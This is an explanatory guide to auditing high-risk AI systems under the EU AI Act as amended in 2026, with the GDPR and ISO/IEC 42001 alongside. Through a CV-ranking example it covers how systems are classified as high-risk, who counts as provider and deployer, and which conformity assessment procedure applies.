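# Auditing high-risk AI systems: EU conformity assessment, data protection law and ISO/IEC 42001

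## What an audit of a high-risk AI system is and which rules call for one

An audit of an AI system checks the system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, against written requirements. In the European Union, the most important requirements come from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act bans a few practices and places few or no duties on most AI systems. High-risk systems fall between these two groups. According to the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, these are uses of AI that can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as robot-assisted surgery, exam scoring and credit scoring. Before such a system goes on sale or into use, it must undergo a conformity assessment, which is the process of showing that it meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping,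 transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Two other sets of rules often apply to the same system. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs any personal data the system handles. ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard, describes how an organisation should manage its work with AI.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act, postponing the high-risk rules and rewriting some of them. Older guides, such as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025), are still useful for understanding the general structure of an assessment, but they were written before the dates changed.

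### A CV-ranking system and the two firms behind it

Suppose firm A sells software that reads CVs and ranks the applicants for a vacancy. Employer B, a private company with 2,000 staff, uses the ranking to decide whom to interview.

Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes recruitment. The entry, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The European Commission's help-desk page *Employment* gives automated job matching and ranking tools as an example, and cites the concern that AI in recruitment may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination. Some systems on the list can escape the high-risk label, but a tool that ranks people for jobs is unlikely to.

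Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, A is the provider because it develops the system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. B is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority for professional purposes. The roles depend on what each firm does, so if B had built the ranker for its own recruiters, it would be both provider and deployer.

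Most of the burden of proof falls on the provider, A, which chose the training data and wrote the technical documentation. The deployer, B, has fewer duties. It must follow A's instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and tell its workers and the applicants about it. A knows how the model works and how it performed in testing, but only B can see who applies for its jobs and whether its recruiters ever look past the top ten names. An auditor who sees only one firm's files therefore misses about half of the relevant evidence.

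### How EU product law works

The AI Act takes its method from EU law on toys, lifts and medical devices. European legislators once wrote technical details directly into each law, which Deli-Vidács (2024), in *The Blue Guide*, calls the Old Approach. From 1985, under the New Approach, they wrote only "essential requirements" into legislation and left the details to standards. A 2008 package, the New Legislative Framework, turned this approach into a common template. The template supplies reference provisions for each product law, including the procedures for assessing products and the rules for the bodies that assess them (Ashton, 2026, *European product act*). Cooley's *Proposed Revision of EU's New Legislative Framework for CE-Marked Products* (2025) counts 30 legal acts that follow it.

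An essential requirement states what result a system must achieve but not how to achieve it. For instance, the AI Act requires A's ranker to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, without giving a figure. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill such gaps. European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal cites a standard, a firm that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that the firm meets the requirements the standard covers until somebody shows otherwise. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a firm that doesn't use one must show from scratch that its own solution meets the requirements, which is usually slower and less certain.

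Once the requirements are settled, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment. It may assess some products alone, but for others it must involve a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. The manufacturer then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the result, and affixes the CE marking, which can be digital for software. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement, though many buyers take it for an authority's approval. Often nobody outside the firm has examined the product before it is sold.

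The outside check comes later, from market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that inspect products on the market and can order a firm to correct or withdraw them. Because the system trusts manufacturers this far at the start, it needs a strong check at the end, and the present one is weak. Ashton cites a 2026 Commission report that judged market surveillance "insufficient". Authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before. Those figures cover products in general, and authorities may well give high-risk AI more attention than ordinary consumer goods. Still, A's own assessment could easily be the closest examination its ranker gets for years.

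A second weakness of product law, and one that matters for software, is that it concentrates on the moment when a product first reaches the market. A 2022 Commission evaluation, summarised by Ashton, found that this fits badly with products that people later repair or recycle. It fits even less well with an AI model that its maker retrains every few months. The AI Act therefore requires monitoring after release and a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

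### From safety to fundamental rights

The AI Act has a wider purpose than toy law, which protects children from hazards such as choking. Article 1 of the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* describes that purpose as a high level of protection of health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU Charter. Fundamental rights matter most for A's ranker. A bad shortlist doesn't physically hurt anyone, but applicants may miss out on jobs because of their sex, age or origin, and most will never find out.

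The method may not carry over. Engineers can agree on the size of a part that a child might swallow, and a laboratory can measure it. A standard can likewise call for A to compare how often its ranker shortlists women and men. It is much harder to set the difference in rates at which the ranking becomes unlawful, because that depends on the job, the employer's justification and ultimately a court's decision.

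Consumer and employer groups have both raised versions of this worry about standards in general. Ashton reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, wants to replace the present system with an independent mechanism inside the Commission, where lawyers as well as technical experts could assess standards against fundamental rights. The employers' federation BusinessEurope wants an early quality check on draft laws and standardisation requests, partly so that political questions do not end up with standards committees. Both proposals assume that a technical committee is the wrong place to settle some questions. An auditor should likewise treat the presumption of conformity as limited to the requirements of the AI Act. It would not protect B if a rejected applicant sued under equality law.

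### Who audits, and what

The AI Act, as amended, defines 70 terms, including "conformity assessment" but not "audit". Conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the Act's requirements. Annex VII uses "audit" for the periodic checks by which a notified body makes sure that a provider still applies its quality management system. The Digital Services Act makes an audit a duty in its own right, obliging very large online platforms to pay for an independent one every year. Readers who understand "audit" in that sense will assume that an outsider has examined A's ranker, which the AI Act does not require.

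Auditors usually classify audits by who does them. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer examines its supplier, as B might do before it signs a contract with A. A third-party audit is done by a body independent of both. The Act prescribes a first-party audit for most uses in Annex III, including recruitment. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, providers must follow a procedure called internal control, which involves no notified body. A may also hire outside experts, and a cautious firm probably would, but their report would not have the legal standing of a notified body's certificate. The procedure allows the people who built the ranker to examine it themselves. B has no duty under the Act to audit A and no general right to do so, so it must negotiate any access beyond the instructions for use.

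Audits also differ in what they examine. An examiner audits the system by running the ranker on test CVs, measuring the results and comparing them with the documentation. An examiner audits the organisation by looking at its management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes by which A decides who approves a release or what happens after a complaint. The two kinds of audit take different skills, and iTeh's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* describes a European technical report that refers to different ISO standards for the bodies that do such work, including ISO/IEC 17065 for those that certify products and ISO/IEC 17021-1 for those that certify management systems.

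The AI Act's own procedures examine both the organisation and the system. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to verify its quality management system, check the technical documentation against the requirements for the system, and verify that its design and development process matches that documentation. When a notified body carries out the assessment, the European Commission's *Annex VII* requires it to examine the quality management system and the technical documentation too. Combining the two makes sense because a test result describes only the version tested, and only evidence about the organisation gives grounds to expect that the provider will treat the next version with the same care.

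### What each set of rules examines

The GDPR places its duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For B's vacancies, the controller is B. Where processing is likely to create a high risk for people, Article 35 requires the controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before the processing starts. ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary standard. An organisation that adopts it may then ask a certification body to audit its AI management system.

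| | Object of the examination | Who is responsible | Compulsory? | Resulting document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The high-risk system and the provider's quality management system | The provider (A) | Yes, before sale or first use | EU declaration of conformity, with technical documentation behind it; also a certificate if a notified body takes part |
| GDPR | The processing of personal data and its risks to people | The controller (B, for its own recruitment) | Yes, where a high risk is likely | DPIA |
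| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's AI management system | The organisation that adopts the standard (A, B or both) | No | Certificate, if the organisation seeks one and passes |

None of these documents replaces another. A's declaration of conformity does not relieve B of its DPIA, because Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as amended in 2026, leaves the GDPR intact apart from narrow provisions on particular uses of data. B would learn something about how A works from an ISO certificate held by A, but little about how well the ranker treats applicants.

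The AI Act also requires some deployers to produce a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). This requirement applies to public authorities and to those who use AI to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. It also applies to private firms that provide public services. B does not need a FRIA because it is a private company hiring for itself, but a city council using the same software would.

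### When the duties begin

The AI Act's high-risk requirements will apply to the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already fall under EU product law, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, so the delays are 16 and 12 months.

The European Union gives two main reasons in the recitals of the amendment. The standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment in the member states. Firms would have had to prove compliance without the usual means, at a cost the legislators thought disproportionate. According to the timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. The standards organisations missed that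 deadline and an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

So the main cause of the delay has only partly gone away, and the amended Act fixes the new dates whether or not the standards are ready. A should therefore plan for the possibility that it may have to assess its ranker against several requirements without a harmonised standard. Internal control allows this, but A would have more to justify.

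If A has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that design without a conformity assessment until it makes a significant change to it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. For a product under constant development, the exemption may not last long, and A would need records showing what the design was on the 2027 cut-off date.

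The postponement does not change B's other obligations. The GDPR has applied since 2018, and EU equality law is older. B must still complete its DPIA before it starts using the ranker, and a rejected applicant can already bring a discrimination claim.

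## Deciding whether the system is high-risk

Everything else in an AI Act audit depends on the classification under Article 6. The provider makes that classification itself, before it sells the system or puts it into use, and no authority has to approve it first. An auditor should therefore work it out afresh instead of copying it from the provider's file. There are five questions, in this order:

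1. Is it an AI system, as the Act defines one?
2. What is its intended purpose?
3. Is it a safety component of a product under the EU laws in Annex I, or such a product itself, and must that product undergo a third-party assessment? If so, it is high-risk under Article 6(1).
4. Does its intended purpose include a use on the list in Annex III? If so, it is high-risk under Article 6(2), unless the answer to the last question is yes.
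5. Does it meet one of the four conditions in Article 6(3), without profiling people? If so, it is exempt.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the fullest official reading of these rules. It came out on 19 May, after the 2 February deadline set by Article 6(5). The consultation closed on 23 June, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. Even a final version would not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The draft is still the best guide to how authorities will read Article 6, except where the July amendment has made it out of date.

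Before asking the first question, an auditor should rule out the practices that Article 5 bans, because a ban takes precedence over a high-risk classification. For employment, the European Commission highlights the ban on AI that infers emotions in the workplace.

### What the system is and what it is for

Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or recommendations. Firm A's ranker does this. If a recruiter writes a rule that rejects every applicant without a driving licence, a filter applying that rule infers nothing and is probably not an AI system under the Act, though it could still break equality law.

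A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions for use, the technical documentation, and sales materials and statements. An auditor therefore has to read the provider's website and sales presentations as well as the manual. If the manual describes the system as a "document organiser" but the website advertises "your ten best candidates by lunchtime", its intended purpose is recruitment.

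This matters most for general-purpose systems, such as chatbots, which can do many things that nobody has listed. The European Commission considers such a system high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, especially where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Forbidding a use in the terms of service does not help if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. Any limits have to be clear, concrete and the same in all the provider's materials.

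That reading is open to challenge because the Act ties intended purpose to what the provider has specified and treats reasonably foreseeable misuse separately. The draft comes close to inferring a purpose from the provider's silence. A chatbot provider might well contest this in court, but it would be unwise to rely on winning when planning compliance.

### AI in regulated products

Article 6(1) concerns products that already fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under this article if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product requires a third-party conformity assessment.

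The European Union rewrote the definition of "safety component" in July 2026 because the old one risked making more systems high-risk than the legislators thought justified. A safety component is now one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. A component has a safety function if its provider means it to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. Three new paragraphs in Article 6 mark the limits:

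- **Article 6(1a):** AI is not a safety component if its only use is for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- **Article 6(1b):** It is a safety component all the same if its failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety.
- **Article 6(1c):** A product does not meet the second condition if it needs a third-party assessment solely because of other risks, such as electromagnetic interference that does not affect health and safety.

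Two examples in the European Commission's draft predate the amendment but still show how to tell whether a system is a safety component. One system adjusts combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the system is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire. Another system learns a household's habits and schedules the heating. It is not a safety component, because a failure would only leave the house cold or raise the bill.

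The two halves of the definition call for different evidence. To find a safety function, an auditor reads the provider's description of the system's purpose. To judge the effects of failure, the auditor needs the architecture and an analysis of how the system can go wrong; the provider's description is much weaker evidence here. It is unsettled whether damage to property alone counts, because the definition mentions property but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. If a convenience feature's failure could flood an empty cellar but hurt nobody, that risk seems not to count, though a court might read the provisions together and disagree.

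Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid the outside assessor by following harmonised standards. The Commission considers the AI in such a product high-risk whichever procedure the manufacturer chooses. The exemption in Article 6(3) is not available for this route. A later section covers further complications in the rules for medical devices and machinery. A's ranker is not part of any product under Annex I, so its classification depends on Annex III.

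### The eight areas in Annex III

Annex III has eight numbered areas, each with its own list of uses:

1. Biometrics, such as remote identification and emotion recognition
2. Critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity
3. Education and vocational training, such as admissions and the marking of students' work
4. Employment, workers' management and access to self-employment
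5. Essential private and public services and benefits, such as credit scoring, health insurance pricing and the handling of emergency calls
6. Law enforcement, such as evaluating the reliability of evidence
7. Migration, asylum and border control, such as help with examining visa applications
8. The administration of justice and democratic processes, such as assisting judges or influencing elections

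A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it has one of the specific uses on the list. The list is exhaustive, but the Commission can change it by delegated act and must review it every year. Payroll software for a hospital, for example, is about employment in the everyday sense, but paying people their contractual salary is not a listed use.

The European Commission interprets the listed uses broadly, however. A recruitment system is high-risk if it appreciably influences the process, for instance by drawing up a shortlist or moving some applicants up the queue, even if it does not decide who gets the job. AI that targets job advertisements at particular people on social media is also high-risk, because it affects who hears about the vacancy. Placing the same advertisement on an engineering website, where every visitor can see it, is not high-risk.

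The draft also gives two examples involving job descriptions. A tool is exempt if it writes the description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has already chosen. A tool that decides which qualifications the job needs is high-risk, because those qualifications can determine who has a chance of getting the job.

Having a human take the final decision does not change a system's classification. In the draft's example of a high-risk ranking tool, recruiters are free to override the tool. Human involvement does not alter the system's purpose, and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway. A provider can use the human's role only as evidence for the exemption, to show that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory, or that the system merely improves finished human work.

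A provider also cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting a system into parts. Suppose A replaced its ranker with three AI agents: one extracts skills from each CV, another compares them with the vacancy, and a third drafts the list of people to invite. If the agents' joint outputs materially influence decisions about individual applicants, the Commission would treat all three as a single high-risk system, even if the first agent would have been exempt on its own.

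The draft is less clear about whether a harmless module in such a chain can be exempt. One paragraph leaves the exemption available to procedural or preparatory functions that are "genuinely separable" and do not feed the outputs that matter. A later paragraph appears to deny it to any system that is part of a complex interconnected system, and gives agentic systems as the example. Until the Commission reconciles the two paragraphs, a cautious provider would assume that the stricter one applies.

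### The exemption in Article 6(3)

The exemption, which the European Commission calls the "filter", removes systems from the high-risk category if they are on the Annex III list but have little effect on the decisions made in the listed areas. A system qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions. The examples in this table come from the Commission's draft.

| Condition | Example that can qualify | Example that does not |
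|---|---|---|
| (a) A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in a finished piece of work | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a human properly reviews it | Comparing officials' past eligibility checks for quality assurance | Inferring criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
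| (d) A task that prepares for an assessment | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in the case |

The Commission wants authorities to interpret the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Its draft is slightly unclear about what a provider has to prove. It rules out any separate assessment of whether the system poses a significant risk, but it also requires the conditions to be read in light of the principle that the system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision. An auditor should therefore ask for evidence of which condition the system meets and why its output does not materially influence the outcome.

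Under Article 6(3), an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. AI always involves automated processing, so the remaining questions are whether the system processes personal data and whether it does so to evaluate personal aspects of someone.

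The profiling rule fits the logic of the exemption, which is for systems that leave judging people to someone else. A profile is already a judgement of a person, and whoever makes the decision starts from it. A's ranker predicts from a CV how well someone would do a job, so A cannot use the exemption, however much discretion its customers keep.

Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling if the system draws no conclusions about them. The people profiled can also be different from those the decision concerns. The draft describes a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The tool might have met condition (c) if it had only looked for inconsistencies, but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

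The profiling rule applies only to systems whose purpose is on the Annex III list, so profiling alone does not make a system high-risk. An online shop that profiles its customers to recommend shoes has to comply with the GDPR, but the rule does not cover its system because Annex III does not list product recommendation.

### What an exempt provider must still do

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before release and show it to a national authority on request. It must also register the system in the EU database. The European Union kept both duties in the 2026 amendment, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortened the database entry. The provider must still state which condition it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its grounds for claiming the exemption or list the member states where the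 system is available.

The reasons may therefore exist only in the provider's own file, so that file is worth examining closely. A good file describes the intended purpose in the same words as the sales materials, includes samples of real output, covers each element of profiling separately and lists every other system that receives the output. Stating that the recruiter always decides is not sufficient.

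A firm that concludes its system is not on the Annex III list does not have to prepare this documentation or register the system. The practical result may be similar, but only a system that is on the list but exempt leaves a public record.

### How a customer or reseller becomes the provider

The provider's duties can pass to someone else after a system is on the market. The European Commission sets out the three cases in Article 25(1), which apply to distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties:

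- They put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system. If a recruitment agency sells A's ranker under the agency's brand, the agency becomes the provider, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
- They substantially modify a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk. B might do this by retraining the ranker on its own hiring records.
- They change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

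In each case the original firm stops being the provider of that specific system. Under Article 25(2), which the European Union expanded in 2026, the firm must still cooperate closely with the new provider and supply the information, technical access and help that the new provider needs to comply. Where relevant, this includes technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, an account of known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. The original firm can now be fined if it fails to do this.

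The original provider has these duties unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. This exception makes sense for a chatbot or a document tool, but A could hardly use it for the ranker, which is high-risk from the start.

If A remains the provider but builds its ranker on another company's language model, Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that A needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components have no such duty, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. An auditor should ask for this agreement early, because without it A may be unable to answer basic questions about the model's behaviour.

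### Classifying the ranker and three similar tools

| Tool | Use on the Annex III list? | Exempt? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's CV ranker | Yes | No, because it profiles applicants | High-risk |
| Interview scheduler | Probably not, if it only books times | Probably, if it is on the list at all | Not high-risk |
| CV formatter | Possibly | Yes, if it only converts or standardises | Not high-risk when sold separately |
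| General chatbot used to rank CVs | Yes | No, because it profiles applicants | High-risk, but the identity of the provider varies |

The scheduler is the easiest of the three variants to classify. The law firm McCann FitzGerald reads the draft, in *Employment Spotlight*, as leaving purely logistical functions either outside the scope or eligible for the exemption. Booking rooms for people a recruiter has already chosen is such a function. The answer would change if the scheduler offered the best slots to applicants with high predicted scores, or dropped those who took more than a day to reply. The second rule could unintentionally exclude people with caring duties. An auditor should look for small features like these, since a product team may add them without thinking of them as selection.

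For the CV formatter, the European Commission gives two relevant examples of work that can count as preparatory: converting file formats and sorting degrees into standard categories without giving them any weight. The provider would then document the assessment and register the tool. The exemption is harder to justify if the formatter highlights "relevant" experience, because it is then judging what matters. The exemption also depends on where the output goes. A formatter that prepares CVs for a human reader can be exempt, but the same code inside A's ranker is part of the high-risk system because the scores are based on its output.

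The chatbot is the most awkward case. Suppose B's recruiters paste CVs into a general chatbot made by firm C and ask it for the best ten. That use is high-risk, whoever made the software. Under the draft's approach, C is the provider of a high-risk system if it advertises its chatbot for every kind of office work and never clearly excludes recruitment. If C clearly excludes recruitment in all its materials, B may have changed the chatbot's intended purpose and become the provider. B would then have to carry out a conformity assessment of a model it did not build, and C would not have to give B any documentation, because it had forbidden the use.

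It is unclear how much B must do before it has "modified" the purpose. A company-wide ranking tool built on C's chatbot, with a standard prompt and a link to the applicant database, looks like a clear case. The case is much weaker if a single recruiter tries ranking applicants with the chatbot once. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle this. Until then, B's safest course is to forbid recruiters from using the chatbot this way and check that they comply, or to buy a tool whose maker accepts the provider's role.

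### Whether the exemption lets too many systems through

The main argument against the exemption is that the provider decides whether it applies and saves money if it does. A high-risk system needs testing, full technical documentation and a conformity assessment, while an exempt one needs only a documented assessment and a database entry. A provider with a borderline product therefore has good reason to call its output "supporting information", and nobody checks that description before release. Rejected applicants are unlikely to discover that a system was wrongly classified, and the shorter database entry gives journalists and researchers less information.

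An open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain raises a similar concern about self-declaration, though for the most advanced AI models rather than recruitment tools (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The signatories argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them.

One argument for the exemption is that Annex III is broad. If authorities read "recruitment" as widely as the Commission proposes, then without an exemption a tool that converts file formats might need the same assessment as one that ranks candidates. That would be expensive and protect hardly anyone. Businesses can also reasonably argue that the exemption is already narrow. The law firm McCann FitzGerald says it offers "limited relief". In *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, another law firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, says it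 thinks the Commission's draft significantly broadens the high-risk rules in practice.

The defenders have the better case for tools that score or rank people. The profiling rule excludes almost all such tools from the exemption, and a provider that claimed it for one would make its error visible in a public database. The critics are more convincing about tools that search, extract or summarise. A program that condenses a four-page CV into five lines has to select what to leave out, and a recruiter with 300 applications may read only the summary. The provider and an auditor could disagree in good faith about such a program, with the provider classing its work as preparation and the auditor classing it as evaluation.

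A larger gap than the exemption may be products that firms decide fall outside Annex III. A firm that wants to avoid attention has little reason to claim and register an exemption when it can make that decision instead. An auditor who examines only the registered exemptions would miss every such product. It is better to ask A for a list of all its recruitment products and B for a list of all the software its recruiters use, and then to ask why any of them were judged to fall outside Annex III.

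## Choosing the conformity assessment route

Article 43 of the AI Act determines who assesses a high-risk system before release. In seven of the eight areas of Annex III, the provider must carry out this assessment alone, by internal control. In the eighth, biometrics, the route depends on which standards the provider has applied. The 2026 amendment did not change these rules, which are in Article 43(1) and (2).

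| Type of system | Procedure | Assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, including recruitment | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider prefers | The provider or a notified body |
| Biometrics in all other cases | Annex VII | A notified body that the provider chooses |
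| The same, but for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions | Annex VII | A market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
| AI in products under Annex I, Section A | The procedure in the product law, which a later section covers | Depends on the product law |

Common specifications are technical requirements that the Commission can adopt itself when suitable standards are missing. The wording for points 2 to 8 is mandatory, so firm A could not choose Annex VII even if a large customer asked for a notified body's certificate.

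### Why biometric systems need a notified body for now

The biometric uses on the list are remote identification (such as picking a face out of a crowd), sorting people by sensitive or protected traits, and emotion recognition. Checking that someone is who they claim to be, as a phone does when it unlocks, is not on the list. The text in *Article 43 conformity assessment* gives four cases in which the provider of a listed system must use Annex VII:

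- No harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available.
- The provider has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it.
- Common specifications exist but the provider has not applied them.
- The Official Journal has published a standard with a restriction. Annex VII is then compulsory only for the restricted part.

At present the first case applies. The only standard that the European Parliamentary Research Service listed as published by October 2026 concerns quality management, a duty under Article 17. The condition for internal control concerns Articles 8 to 15, so a biometrics provider could follow that standard fully and still need a notified body. Common specifications have not filled the gap either, and the European Union gave their delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

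The remaining standards will probably arrive one at a time, and it is unclear from Article 43 how much of a system the notified body must assess in the meantime. For example, the Official Journal might cite a standard on risk management but none yet on robustness. The fourth case allows the notified body to assess only the restricted part, but the other three contain no such limit. A cautious provider would submit the whole system until standards cover every requirement.

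The missing standards still matter when a notified body assesses the system, because it has to apply the same open-ended wording as everyone else. Two bodies could disagree about what accuracy is "appropriate" for a face-matching system, and the provider is free to choose between them.

The missing standards do not change A's route, because Article 43(2) does not make it conditional on them. Without standards, a biometrics provider has to use an outside assessor, while A still decides for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means for a CV ranker. This is rather odd, since the Act relies on self-assessment for most high-risk systems even when there are no agreed standards, which is when self-assessment is hardest to do well.

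### Internal control, step by step

Under Annex VI, the provider first checks its quality management system against Article 17, which covers matters such as design control, testing, data management and serious incident reporting. It then checks the technical documentation against Articles 8 to 15. Finally, it checks that the documentation is consistent with its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after release.

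The last step catches outdated documentation, a common failure in software. If A's engineers replaced the ranking model in March and the documentation still describes the January version, every test result in the file may be accurate but not apply to the product on sale.

Under Annex VI, the provider draws up its declaration of conformity without receiving a certificate from anyone. The declaration has no expiry date and holds until a substantial modification. Annex VI does not require a separate assessment report, so a provider could finish the procedure with little written evidence of how it reached its conclusion. An auditor should ask for a dated record that gives, for each requirement, the evidence, the person who judged it and the reasons. The *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, covers the whole process, and a small firm could use it as a starting point.

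*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) points out that Annex VI has no equivalent of the surveillance that follows a notified body's approval. The provider must keep its quality management system running and monitor the product after release, but Annex VI requires it to assess those arrangements only once. All four authors work for Germany's national accreditation body, so they know the subject well, though their employer accredits outside assessors and so may have an interest in their use.

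### Assessment by a notified body, step by step

Annex VII largely follows Module H1, a template from the 2008 product framework, according to Jacobs and colleagues. The provider first applies for approval of its quality management system. According to SpringLex's *Annex 7*, the application must cover everything in Article 17 and describe how the provider keeps the system adequate and effective. The provider must also declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, so it cannot run two assessments in parallel and choose the more favourable one. The notified body then gives a reasoned decision.

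A separate application covers the technical documentation of the AI system. Here the notified body has considerable powers, though it cannot use all of them from the start:

- **Data:** It gets full access to the training, validation and testing data sets, where this is relevant and as far as it needs them. The provider can grant access remotely, for example through a programming interface.
- **Tests:** It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's own tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
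- **Models:** It can examine the trained model, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient. It must give reasons for the request, and the law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies.

A provider that builds on another company's model may not have the model's parameters. Its written agreement with the supplier under Article 25(4) should therefore cover requests from a notified body. Otherwise, the assessment could stall and the provider could do nothing about it.

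If the system passes, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". If it fails, the notified body must explain why in detail. If it fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again, which for a large model could cost far more than the assessment.

Under Article 44, certificates for Annex III systems last up to four years, and those for AI in Annex I products up to five. The notified body can renew them for further periods of the same length after a reassessment. If it finds that a system no longer complies, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the fault in time. SpringLex's *Article 45 Information obligations of notified bodies* shows that the notified body must report such decisions, and any refusals, to its national authority. It must also tell other notified bodies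 about refusals, which makes it harder for a provider to take a refused system to another body unnoticed.

The notified body continues its surveillance of the provider while the approval is in force. According to the copy of Annex VII on euaiact.com, the provider must give it access to the premises where systems are designed, developed and tested, and the notified body carries out periodic audits and may retest certified systems during them. The provider must also tell the notified body about planned changes that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Annex 7*, the notified body decides whether such a change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

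### Declaration, CE marking and registration

Both procedures lead to the same three formalities. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the 2026 changes in the text of the Act, so it is convenient for checking the current wording.

The provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and keeps it, with the technical documentation, for ten years after the system's release. Annex V prescribes the contents, which include the system's name and type, any standards used, any notified body and certificate, and the name and function of the person who signs. If the system processes personal data, the declaration must also state that the system complies with EU data protection law, but Annex VI does not require anyone to check this. Whoever signs for A should ask for separate evidence of compliance, because A is responsible for a false statement in the declaration even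 if the rest of the assessment was sound.

The provider then affixes the CE marking. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. A buyer who sees a CE marking without this number can conclude that the provider assessed the system alone.

Before release, the provider registers itself and the system in the EU database. The entry includes the intended purpose, a short account of the data and logic the system uses, and a copy of the declaration. Most entries are public, but those for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers. Public authorities that use a high-risk system must also register that use. Employer B does not have to register its use because it is a private company, but a city council using the same ranker would have to.

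Under Article 46, a market surveillance authority can allow specific high-risk systems onto the market in its own country before their conformity assessment is complete. It can do so only for exceptional reasons of public security or to protect life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The authorisation is temporary, and the authority can grant it only if it concludes that the system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system without authorisation and request it during or after use. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and discard all the results. A shortage of notified bodies is not one of the listed reasons, so a biometrics firm should not expect to use Article 46 just because it is waiting for a notified body.

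### How an organisation becomes a notified body

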